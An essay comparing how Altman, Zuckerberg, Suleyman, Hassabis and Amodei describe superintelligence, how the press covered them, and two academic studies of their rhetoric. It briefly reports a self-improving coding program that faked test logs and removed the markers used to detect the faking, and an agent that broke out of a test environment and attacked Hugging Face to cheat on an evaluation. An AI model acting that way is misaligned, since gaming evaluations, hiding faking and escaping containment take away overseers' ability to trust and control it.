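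Altman suggests two steps for safety. First, researchers should solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably acts on what people collectively want over the long term. He uses social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Companies and governments should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

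### Eleven news reports compared

In his most famous forecast, Altman wrote that it is "possible" that superintelligence will arrive in a few thousand days, but that "it may take longer". Most reporters in September 2024 quoted the whole sentence, but the headlines varied. Morris kept "could be" in the headline and explained that 2,000 days is about 5.5 years and 5,000 is nearly 14. TechRadar also hedged in its headline, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares we could have superintelligence*, but said that superintelligence is more commonly known as AGI. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"*, left out the date, which appeared only in the text.

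Other headlines overstated Altman's claim. Tom's Guide's *AI will be more intelligent than humans 'in a few thousand days'* presented a possibility as a certainty, and Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* did much the same. VentureBeat quoted Altman's hedge, then calculated that a thousand days is 2.7 years, much sooner than the five years it said most experts expect. Altman wrote "a few thousand", and even 2,000 days is longer than five years.

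Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) was the most skeptical of these seven reports and the only one to drop the hedge altogether. It reported that, in Altman's view, superintelligence "is coming" in a few thousand days. It added that OpenAI was about to raise around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which gave Altman "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become.

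In June 2025, Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can produce novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring useful robots. The Washington Times kept "may" but left out "likely". TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* quoted both but concluded that his vision had no room for doubt. *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* (Jackson, 2025) omitted these forecasts and focused on jobs, energy and brain implants. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) quoted the forecasts accurately and explained that Altman did not mean fully automatic self-improvement.

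| Report | Key words of headline or opening | Hedges in the text | Outside expert or evidence | Altman's financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"The Intelligence Age"** | | | | |
| Morris | "could be" | Kept | None | Not named |
| TechRadar | "could have" | Kept | None | Not named |
| The Decoder | "next leap in prosperity" | Kept | None | Not named |
| Tom's Guide | "will be" | Kept | None | Not named |
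| Fox Business | "sooner than you think" | Kept | None on the forecast | Not named |
| VentureBeat | superintelligence "soon" | Kept, then misread | None | Mentioned as other people's suspicion |
| Axios | "hazy" | Dropped | Skeptics described, none quoted | Named |
| **"The Gentle Singularity"** | | | | |
| The Washington Times | "close" | Partly dropped | None | Named |
| TechRadar | "within our grasp" | Kept | Apple research paper | Not named |
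| Jackson | "will transform" | Dated forecasts left out | Energy and water figures | Not named |
| Kahn | "Past the event horizon?" | Kept | Research on self-improving code | Not named |

Eight of the eleven reports don't mention that Altman's company stood to gain from what he predicted, and none quotes an independent expert responding to him. The only two that explicitly name his interest, Axios and The Washington Times, are also the only two that dropped hedges when they reported his dated forecasts, so a skeptical report isn't necessarily an accurate one. Eleven reports are too few to estimate rates for the press as a whole, but several come from large business and technology outlets.

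Three of the four reports from 2025 brought in outside evidence, with mixed results. TechRadar contrasted Altman's views with an Apple paper in which the performance of reasoning models fell to zero once puzzles became complex enough. The paper gives good reason to doubt his confidence, but it covered only models from early 2025 or before and could not show how later ones would perform.

Jackson challenged Altman's claim that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. The claim was worth checking, but Jackson's check was flawed. According to Jackson, the International Energy Agency found that one ChatGPT prompt uses 10 terawatt-hours a year more than all Google searches. A large nuclear reactor generates about that much in a year, so one prompt can't use it. Jackson also cited a Washington Post finding that a 100-word email takes 519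 milliliters of water, roughly 1,600 times Altman's figure per query, but didn't explain the gap. On electricity, the research group Epoch AI had independently estimated 0.3 watt-hours, close to Altman's number.

Kahn went furthest in testing the central idea. He described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune. It takes a coding test, reads the logs of its own performance, proposes one change to its own code, and takes the test again. It keeps every working version, including those that scored worse, so that it can later branch off from an older one. After 80 generations, its score on SWE-Bench, a common coding test, rose from 20% to 50%.

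The program also sometimes faked logs of tests it had never run. When the researchers rewarded it for faking less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the faking. Kahn concluded that Altman may be right about the event horizon, but that it remains to be seen whether the takeoff will be gentle. Even the first part of that conclusion concedes too much, because a takeoff needs a model that builds a better model, which then builds a still better one, and this program only rewrote the code around a language model without changing the model itself.

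### The critics, and what can be said for Altman

Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay and then objected to it almost line by line. Altman reassures readers that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people did both in 1000 BCE, so the promise means little more than that people will be alive. He also thought Altman's claim that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything" was true only of changes that leave them alive and able to compete.

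Altman expects some people to "plug in" to machines and slowly merge with them. Mowshowitz compared this to chess, where for a short time a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, until the human had nothing left to add. If other work goes the same way, there is no reason to merge. Altman's partial answer is that people care about other people and not much about machines. Chess supports this, since people still watch human players, but the value of those players lies in playing unaided, which is not a reason to plug in.

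Mowshowitz summarized Altman's safety plan as "solve the alignment problem" and then muddle through. He argued that an AI can't both do what society collectively wants and give each user a lot of freedom unless somebody sets the boundary between them. Altman leaves that to a conversation he says the world should start soon, and doesn't offer a view of his own. Mowshowitz took the essay's message to be that everything is under control and nobody needs to regulate OpenAI. That is a guess about Altman's motive, but the complaint that he avoids the conversation he calls for is fair.

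James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favor of faster growth, was more sympathetic in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, though he began by calling Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". He read the post as an answer to Amodei, who had been warning of 20% unemployment, and to a Pew survey in which only 17% of Americans took a positive view of AI, against 56% of experts. He thought Altman was trying to weaken resistance to superintelligence by making it sound inevitable and gradual. But he found a gentle transition plausible, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. He doubted the short timeline. In June 2025 he saw signs of it in investment and in what executives said, but not in economic data or financial markets.

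Ars Technica was much harsher in April 2026, comparing Altman's statements to "a teenager's first sci-fi novel". It summarized the essay's thesis as AI being "all upside", with no real downsides because people get used to things. That summary is exaggerated, since Altman writes that whole classes of jobs will go away and that a small misalignment could do great harm across hundreds of millions of users. Ars Technica was more accurate about adaptation, which is Altman's answer to nearly every problem he raises.

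Altman deserves credit for some things his critics and reporters overlooked. He put dates on his predictions, which the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Pethokoukis quoted, said made them bold and testable. He also raised the threat to workers' bargaining power himself, in a post meant to encourage investment. When the writer Matt Yglesias wished Altman would say which new policy ideas he had in mind, Mowshowitz defended his silence, arguing that anyone who names a painful trade-off before the public accepts that it is necessary invites attack and gains nothing.

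### A change of tone in 2026

OpenAI partly answered Yglesias in April 2026 with "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", which includes proposals for permanently displaced workers. The title recalls Altman's first essay, but in that essay he wrote that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".

In July Altman went beyond the claim that the takeoff had started, saying on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He still expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Unlike the eleven earlier reports, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put an outside expert's disagreement in the headline. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group argued that the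 agent was pursuing a task people had given it, not goals it had set itself, and that it stopped when OpenAI shut it down.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also saw a problem with Altman's version of the singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the term, described an unmistakable break, which he expected around 2045. If the singularity instead arrives gradually while daily life looks normal, almost any new ability can count as a sign of it, which makes it hard to say what would prove Altman wrong.

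By late August he sounded less triumphant. In an interview with TIME before OpenAI's planned stock market debut, he admitted that the company "clearly had some missteps" and that people were "pretty negative on AI", as ThePrint reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

In October, Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed for developing superintelligence safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He spoke as the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing companies like his. In one proposal, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, had used a similar image as an example of the drastic act that might be needed to stop anyone else from building one. Altman described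 this proposal but did not necessarily favor it. Sixteen months earlier, in "The Gentle Singularity", he had addressed the danger of one company gaining that much power with a wish that superintelligence should be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

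## The visions of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft compared

Zuckerberg has built Meta's whole vision around the danger that only a few people or companies will have superintelligence, which Altman mentions in just part of a sentence in "The Gentle Singularity". Mustafa Suleyman, who set up Microsoft's superintelligence team in 2025, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind worry more that people will lose control of the technology, whoever owns it.

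### Meta: a superintelligence for everyone

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter from July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He gave no example. He said others in the industry wanted to use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output", while Meta would give each person a superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software, which is a very small part of Meta's business. He also thought their main computing device would become glasses that see and hear what the wearer does, which Meta sells.

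He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released as open source, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. A year earlier, he had published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took the change as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back.

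The long essay that Meta published in August 2026 keeps the idea of a personal agent and adds a theory of safety. Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people hold conflicting values. He says safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many agents work for many people and keep one another in check. He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer and with hacking. In the hacking example, one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, defenders would use it to secure every system.

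PPC Land noticed that these thought experiments compare a world where one person has superintelligence with a world where everyone has it, but leave out a world where everyone has some and a few people have much more. Zuckerberg's own plan leads to that third world, because Meta would offer free versions and auction extra computing power. A rich litigant could still buy a better lawyer than a poor one.

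Zuckerberg sums up his case for jobs as "Invention, not automation". He says computing power will always be finite, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If inventing new things pays better than replacing workers, he argues, companies will use AI to invent. But suppose a day's work costs $200 in wages and an AI could do it with $10 of computing. The employer has a reason to keep the worker only if inventors bid the price of computing up more than twentyfold. Zuckerberg also promises the lowest possible prices and calls for data centers to be built faster, which would tend to keep the price of computing down. PPC Land found a counterexample inside Meta, whose Advantage+ tools automate work that advertising buyers used to do and had reached annual sales of more than $75 billion.

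Zuckerberg redefines alignment, too. He thinks most labs use it to impose their own values, and he wants agents that share each user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He concludes that alignment with individuals will have been solved once billions of people use and scrutinize such agents. This doesn't follow, because people may use a product heavily only because it is handy or hard to give up. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, yet Altman's example of misaligned AI was the social media feed.

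The weakest part of the theory concerns AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg concedes that a lab must devote substantial computing power to this or fall behind, and that such an AI pursues its own goals "by definition". He wants people to direct the large majority of the world's machine intelligence, so that the self-improving part stays outnumbered. Yet he also suggests that it might learn to get 100 times as much out of the same hardware. If it runs on a share *s* of the world's computing power, and everyone else's efficiency stays the same, then:

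its share of effective computing power = 100*s* / (100*s* + 1 − *s*)

With 1% of the hardware, it would already have just over half of the total effective computing power, and with 10% it would have about 92%. Reserving most of the chips for people would therefore achieve little unless their agents received the same improvements almost immediately.

Zuckerberg proposes that labs share their models with government officials during training, so that officials can repair weak points in important systems without delaying a release. He thinks even a month's delay could give rivals an advantage. Within Meta, the board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, because, he says, nobody should be the sole decision-maker. But he controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

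### Microsoft: superintelligence with limits

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and joined Microsoft in March 2024. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI at first limited what he could build there. The two companies then renegotiated the deal, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described Microsoft's new superintelligence team as an attempt to catch up.

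In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system forever, and that every lab, start-up and government would have to take part. He says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how this could work. He proposes instead to build systems aimed at particular problems, usually in one field, with real restrictions on how much they do by themselves. In an interview with Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, he called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission".

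He predicts that everyone who wants an AI companion will have a cheap one that helps with learning and daily chores. He also expects medical superintelligence in the next few years and, by 2040, cheap and abundant renewable energy and storage, partly thanks to AI.

Suleyman's evidence is strongest for medicine. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while he says human doctors solve about 20% at best. However, the doctors in that comparison worked without the colleagues, textbooks and search engines they would normally use for a difficult case. Suleyman also uses the result to show the value of specialized superintelligence, but although MAI-DxO had a narrow task, it got its best score by coordinating copies of OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model.

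The companion has the same difficulty, because an assistant that teaches, plans, gives emotional support and carries out tasks is hardly confined to one field. A medical tool that can't act outside a hospital's software is probably easier to contain than a general agent, and Suleyman's plan is reasonable where it sticks to such tools. He also admits that less careful developers might move faster, and that only coordination between companies and governments could prevent this.

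### Google DeepMind: a vision told in interviews

Hassabis has written no comparable essay, so readers have to piece together his vision from interviews and talks. In April 2025 he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI might one day help cure all disease. In *WIRED* that June he described an era of "radical abundance", with new energy sources, longer lives and eventually travel to the stars. The two main dangers he has named are misuse by bad actors and loss of control over increasingly independent systems. In early 2025 he called for an international response to these dangers, with a joint research center modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and an inspection body like the one for nuclear energy.

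On a popular television program, he can reach many times the roughly 600,000 people who read "The Gentle Singularity". But what he says there is harder to pass on, because there is no single text for critics to annotate or politicians to cite. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) mentions him in one sentence, as one of three leaders who had backed calls for caution. That article was admittedly about Amodei, but he could point its readers to essays setting out his position.

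Interviews make checking easier in one way, because an interviewer, unlike an essay's reader, can ask follow-up questions. Asked on *60 Minutes* whether he meant the end of disease, Hassabis said it was within reach, maybe within a decade or so. But he did not say what would count as a cure or what might delay one, which Amodei at least tried to do in writing. Hassabis's forecasts also change from one appearance to the next, so anyone checking them has to decide which interview to use. In March 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, and he has since brought the date closer.

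### Five questions

| | Meta (Zuckerberg) | Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Microsoft (Suleyman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What good? | A personal agent, tutor and inventor's workshop for everyone, and more jobs | Cures for disease, new energy, abundance | Companions, expert medical care, clean energy |
| What danger? | A few institutions, or one AI, hold all the power | Misuse and loss of control | Loss of control over AI that keeps improving |
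| What remedy? | Spread superintelligence widely, partly through open models | Joint international research and inspection | Narrower systems with limited independence |
| When? | Superintelligence in the next few years | AGI in five to ten years, as of March 2025; sooner since | Medicine in a few years, energy before 2040 |
| Who decides? | Individuals, with Meta's board approving release criteria | New international bodies | Companies, governments and the public, in some way still to be settled |

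Each leader promises benefits that match what his company can sell. Zuckerberg offers an agent for every person, and Meta's apps already reach billions of people. Suleyman's companion resembles Copilot, the assistant he came to Microsoft to run. Hassabis talks about disease, and he also founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent company. The visions fit other parts of these businesses less well. Advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter, but PPC Land found no form of the word "advertising" in Zuckerberg's essay. Suleyman promises AI that will "support and grow human roles", while Microsoft sells businesses software that automates office work. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, which has no obvious place in an age of abundance.

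The main danger Zuckerberg describes would come mostly from companies ahead of Meta. Suleyman and Hassabis warn of a danger their own laboratories could cause, which makes them somewhat more believable. But Suleyman had little to lose from the warning, because his team was only starting out, and it is easy to promise to give up maximum capability at that stage. Microsoft would have had more to lose by applying the same limits to OpenAI, in which it owned a large stake.

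None of the three leaders gives a workable answer to the question of who decides. Zuckerberg leaves it to individuals, but Meta would set the limits on their choices. Hassabis would leave it to institutions that don't yet exist. Suleyman asks "who gets to judge?" but doesn't answer.

### How the press received Zuckerberg's essay

Two weeks before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported on his *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, which already contained the essay's central formula, word for word. He also told Axios in an interview before publication that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others talked about. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) used the interview in a same-day summary of the essay, but contrasted his promise of fully private agents with Meta's existing policy, which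 let the company train on nearly every conversation with its AI.

Other summaries stayed closer to Zuckerberg's wording. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* consists largely of quotations and includes Meta's share price but no critic. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* opens with his wish to share AI with "as many people and businesses as possible". The phrase comes from the essay's passage on existential risk, where he wants a great many agents so that they can check one another, but CBS presents it as generosity rather than as an argument about safety.

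Griffin and Wagner included some reporting in their list of takeaways for Bloomberg. They set Zuckerberg's optimism about jobs beside the 8,000 jobs Meta had cut that year. They also followed up his best concrete example, that teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, had received $50,000 bonuses because of tax revenue from a Meta data center. The school board, they found, was already preparing teachers for smaller bonuses in later years. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* added findings from *The New York Times* that the project had involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, and that officials had held no public meeting before announcing it. These are the most useful checks in the coverage, and reporters could make them because Zuckerberg had named a place and a sum, which he seldom did.

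Many of the attacks were about Zuckerberg's motives. Barmann (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Pens Arguably Out of Touch and Self-Serving Manifesto*, granted that Zuckerberg made good points about sharing AI's power, but asked whether he would argue the opposite if Meta were ahead. Dave Lee of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's opinion round-up *Meta* (2026), said Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had failed to build a competitive one. Meta's record gives this suspicion some support, since it turned away from open models in 2025 as it tried to catch up. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

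Platformer reviewed each proposal and found that most suited Meta. One would protect distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, which would let Meta learn cheaply from the labs ahead of it. Platformer's columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of those labs.

Platformer's better objection was that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm so large that learning from it afterwards would be too late, such as an engineered pandemic. He proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. But he would change his approach to the models only "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", and the first example might kill millions of people.

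TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* complained that the essay lacked substance, which is too harsh, since few leaders have explained their theory of safety in such detail. But it correctly pointed out that Zuckerberg cites "recent statistics" on jobs without naming any. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, described a more basic problem to Chan and Ortutay. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

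### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

By autumn the argument had moved from who should own superintelligence to whether people would still be in charge of it. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard about the industry's "silent consensus", his term for the belief that AI will inevitably replace humans as the force that drives society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this belief because they find the outcome inevitable, not because they think it is good. On 18 November OpenAI published a version of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on its website, with a note that the views were his own.

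In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a big lab told her rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. His remark closely fits Ball's description, though one unnamed employee's view is little evidence about the industry.

Then Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and wrote that he had guided Claude through it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded on 22 November with a long post on X. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted his line that the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" next to that problem. Wang rejected a "handover" of society to AI and accused his industry of lazy thinking for treating the present path as inevitable. *Meta AI chief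 makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) also quoted his doubt that humanity could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Three months earlier Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written that letting an AI direct its own goals is not inherently harmful as long as power stays balanced. Both men wanted people in control, but Wang seems much less sure that competition would keep them there.

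Altman took the same side at a *New York Times* conference that month, where he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that these executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. Citing unnamed sources, Mills wrote that some employees there thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems once these had proved safer or wiser. Mills also cited an old company slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei, Mills noted, had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy, and that AI systems would one day lead research and give orders to humans. Mills also cited Amodei's idea, from "Machines of Loving Grace", of an economy in which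 AI systems hand out resources.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied in the article that Amodei had advocated human control of AI in many public remarks, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills herself noted that Amodei had described many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei answered on X the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro wrote that Axios stood by its report. Amodei was rejecting a phrase from the headline, which was the most extreme version of the charge and the easiest to reject. The wording in the article itself was "some decision-making power".

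He also gave a more careful answer, saying that the report confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. That distinction answers several of Mills's examples, since people don't give up self-government by taking a driverless taxi. It works less well for the economy in Amodei's 2024 essay, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei had raised that economy as one possibility, with judgments ultimately derived from human values, and had not recommended it.

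He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talked about human control while building much the same products. Mills had reported that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash. That gave them a reason to denounce the idea loudly, whatever they believed, and gave Amodei a reason to deny it.

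On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the slogan into a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted the labs to agree on these limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal goes further than anything Altman had asked for in "The Gentle Singularity", and outsiders could check whether the labs kept to the limits if the labs could agree on how to measure the gap between AI and people.

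Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued on 5 December that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had expressed such support much more explicitly. Their statements are better evidence about the company than about Amodei, who had by then publicly rejected the idea under his own name.

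## How the essays persuade

Two academic studies of these essays use critical discourse analysis, which closely examines how a text's wording supports or hides relations of power. Both cover Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". They agree that Altman makes the rise of AI sound like the natural next step in human history, but they nearly contradict each other on Amodei's essay.

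### Visions that help make themselves true

Barkett, who compares the two 2024 essays, draws on two lines of social research. The first comes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and society. They define sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed" visions of desirable futures that people expect science and technology to bring. They developed the idea by comparing countries. The American government, for example, promoted nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" program. Barkett argues that OpenAI and Anthropic now promote such visions too, but without the democratic accountability of a government.

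The essays clearly meet the "publicly performed" part of the definition. OpenAI has also endorsed Altman's vision. It opens a company page, *Introducing AI economy stories* (2025), with his claim that the Intelligence Age is beginning, and promises that today's biggest problems "will in fact be solvable". It is much harder to show that people hold the vision collectively. Barkett doesn't claim that they do, and treats the essays as attempts to create an imaginary.

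The second line of research, the sociology of expectations, studies how promises about a technology change what people do now. A promise can attract money, staff and goodwill, which make it more likely to come true. It can also become hard to abandon. According to earlier work summarized in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), this "lock-in" happens because people who have invested need a return and those who made the promises have to deliver.

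### Barkett's four moves

The first technique is to reject the role of prophet before making grand predictions. Amodei is put off by AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", but he goes on to forecast the end of most diseases and a doubled lifespan. Ordinary hedging narrows the claims that follow it, but Barkett thinks Amodei's preface only makes him sound more reasonable.

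Altman's essay doesn't fit this move well, because he never disclaims prophecy. Barkett's example is Altman's sentence "It will not be an entirely positive story", which comes in the second half of the essay. That sentence admits that AI has downsides, which is Barkett's third move, so the two essays share only three moves.

Second, the essays present AGI as where history was already heading. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path leads somewhere whether or not anyone walks it. But Altman's list includes human will, and he warns that society might build too few chips and power plants.

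Barkett quotes Amodei's phrase "this is where humanity was already headed". In the essay, "this" refers to democracy and the rule of law, not AGI, and the sentence begins "If not inevitably". Barkett missed better evidence that Amodei presents AI as inevitable. In the introduction, Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)".

The third move is to admit a problem and then return to the good news. Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, but says that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think". He then says that a lamplighter from the past would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Amodei describes how corruption and weak institutions hold poor countries back, then writes, "Nevertheless, I do see significant reasons for optimism."

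Barkett argues that Amodei's five limits on intelligence mainly make his optimism look calculated. This goes too far, because the limits change his forecast. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year because experiments are slow. Barkett also says Amodei gives a range from 10x to "maybe 1000x", but "maybe 1000x" isn't in the essay. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is 100 to 200 times the normal pace.

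The fourth move is to make the author's company seem indispensable without advertising it, largely through the word "we". Altman writes that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into chips that run AI. His "we" means all of humanity, though only a few companies build the most capable systems. Amodei ends with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real", where "we" could mean Anthropic, the AI industry or everyone reading.

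Barkett adds that neither author mentions competitors and that Amodei names Anthropic only twice. Amodei actually names Anthropic four times, praises AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built, and dedicates the essay to a group of Nobel laureates that includes Hassabis. His praise for a rival's work weakens the argument that he is trying to seem indispensable, as does his statement that it is "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". The entente supports Barkett's argument better, because Amodei says it would need close cooperation between governments and private AI companies.

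Barkett also wrongly attributes the phrase "quasi-religious" to Amodei, and describes his "eternal 1991" as a permanent victory for democracy, though Amodei offers it as an optimistic possibility and writes that democracy's triumph is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". These errors matter more because Barkett draws large conclusions from single words.

Barkett's main conclusion is that the leaders' essays use the same persuasive moves partly because of the position the leaders share, since rival companies have good reasons to sound different. But the essays are hardly independent, because they came out eighteen days apart and Amodei had been a vice president at Altman's company. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the likeness, but two essays can't show how much.

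### Turning sentences into scores

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) applies close reading to a larger set of texts and quantifies the results. "Techno-supremacy doctrine" is Pérez-Urbina's own term for excessive trust in technology to solve social problems. He started with 19 executives and investors and found 32 texts of at least 750 words published since 2017. He then kept two texts from each of the seven people who had written most, and most often, on the subject. Three are investors (Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja), and the others are Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis is not included because he had published nothing that qualified.

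Pérez-Urbina labels individual sentences with codes. Twelve of the codes mark the doctrine itself, three for each of its components:

- Tech goggles means seeing social issues as technical ones.
- Solutionism is a preference for narrow fixes that can be rolled out quickly.
- Techno-chauvinism treats technology as better than other approaches and as the engine of progress.
- The cult of technology is a nearly religious faith in what technology can do.

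Each of these codes has an opposite for sentences that contradict the belief. Ten more codes record how an author responds to worries about AI. Admitting a risk or proposing a remedy outside technology earns points against the doctrine, while proposing a technical remedy or dismissing the worry earns points for it. Pérez-Urbina gives a weight of 2 to the beliefs he considers central and the responses he considers most forceful, and a weight of 1 to the rest.

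He adjusts for length by counting per thousand words:

points from a code = (coded sentences / words in the text) × 1,000 × weight

Adding up the points on each side gives two totals, PRO and ANTI, and from these he calculates two scores:

adherence = PRO − ANTI

balance = the smaller of PRO and ANTI / (PRO + ANTI)

A positive adherence score means the text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0, for a completely one-sided text, to 0.5, for a text with both sides equal.

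Pérez-Urbina illustrates this with an imaginary text of 2,000 words. Six sentences present technology as the engine of progress. That is three per thousand words, which at a weight of 2 gives 6 points. Four sentences overvalue efficiency, or two per thousand words, which at a weight of 1 gives 2 points. Responses to worries about AI add 2 more, so PRO is 10. If ANTI is 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 / 15, or about 0.33. He would call this text favorable to the doctrine and moderately balanced.

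Adherence depends heavily on the weights. If the sentences about progress had a weight of 1 instead of 2, PRO would be 7 and adherence would fall from 5 to 2.

### What the scores show

Pérez-Urbina charts the scores and describes the positions. The average text leans moderately towards the doctrine and is fairly one-sided, but the authors differ widely.

| Author | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
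| Altman | July 2024: moderately in favor | September 2024, "The Intelligence Age": among the four highest |
| Amodei | November 2023: strongly against | October 2024, "Machines of Loving Grace": hopeful, with substantial counterarguments |
| Andreessen | June 2023: strongly in favor | October 2023: among the four highest |
| Khosla | 2017: slightly against | 2024: among the four highest |
| Pichai | 2020: slightly against | 2025: among the four highest |
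| Suleyman | 2023: more favorable than in 2024 | January 2024: against, and more balanced |
| Taneja | 2018: – | 2022: almost perfectly balanced |

In ten of the 14 texts, the author promises a wonderful future and presents technology as what will bring it about. Pérez-Urbina's main example of this is "The Intelligence Age". Two days after that essay appeared, Axios had compared it to Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the two texts are close together in Pérez-Urbina's results.

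He also finds that in 13 of the 14 texts the author admits a risk and then manages, justifies or resolves it in a way that favors technology. The exception is Andreessen, who admits no risks in his manifesto. Altman's warning that people may fight wars over scarce AI is a clear example of the pattern, since he proposes building more of the infrastructure AI runs on. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reported the warning together with his call for cheaper computing. But the pattern also appears in Amodei's 2023 text, the one most strongly opposed to the doctrine, so it doesn't separate enthusiasts from critics very well.

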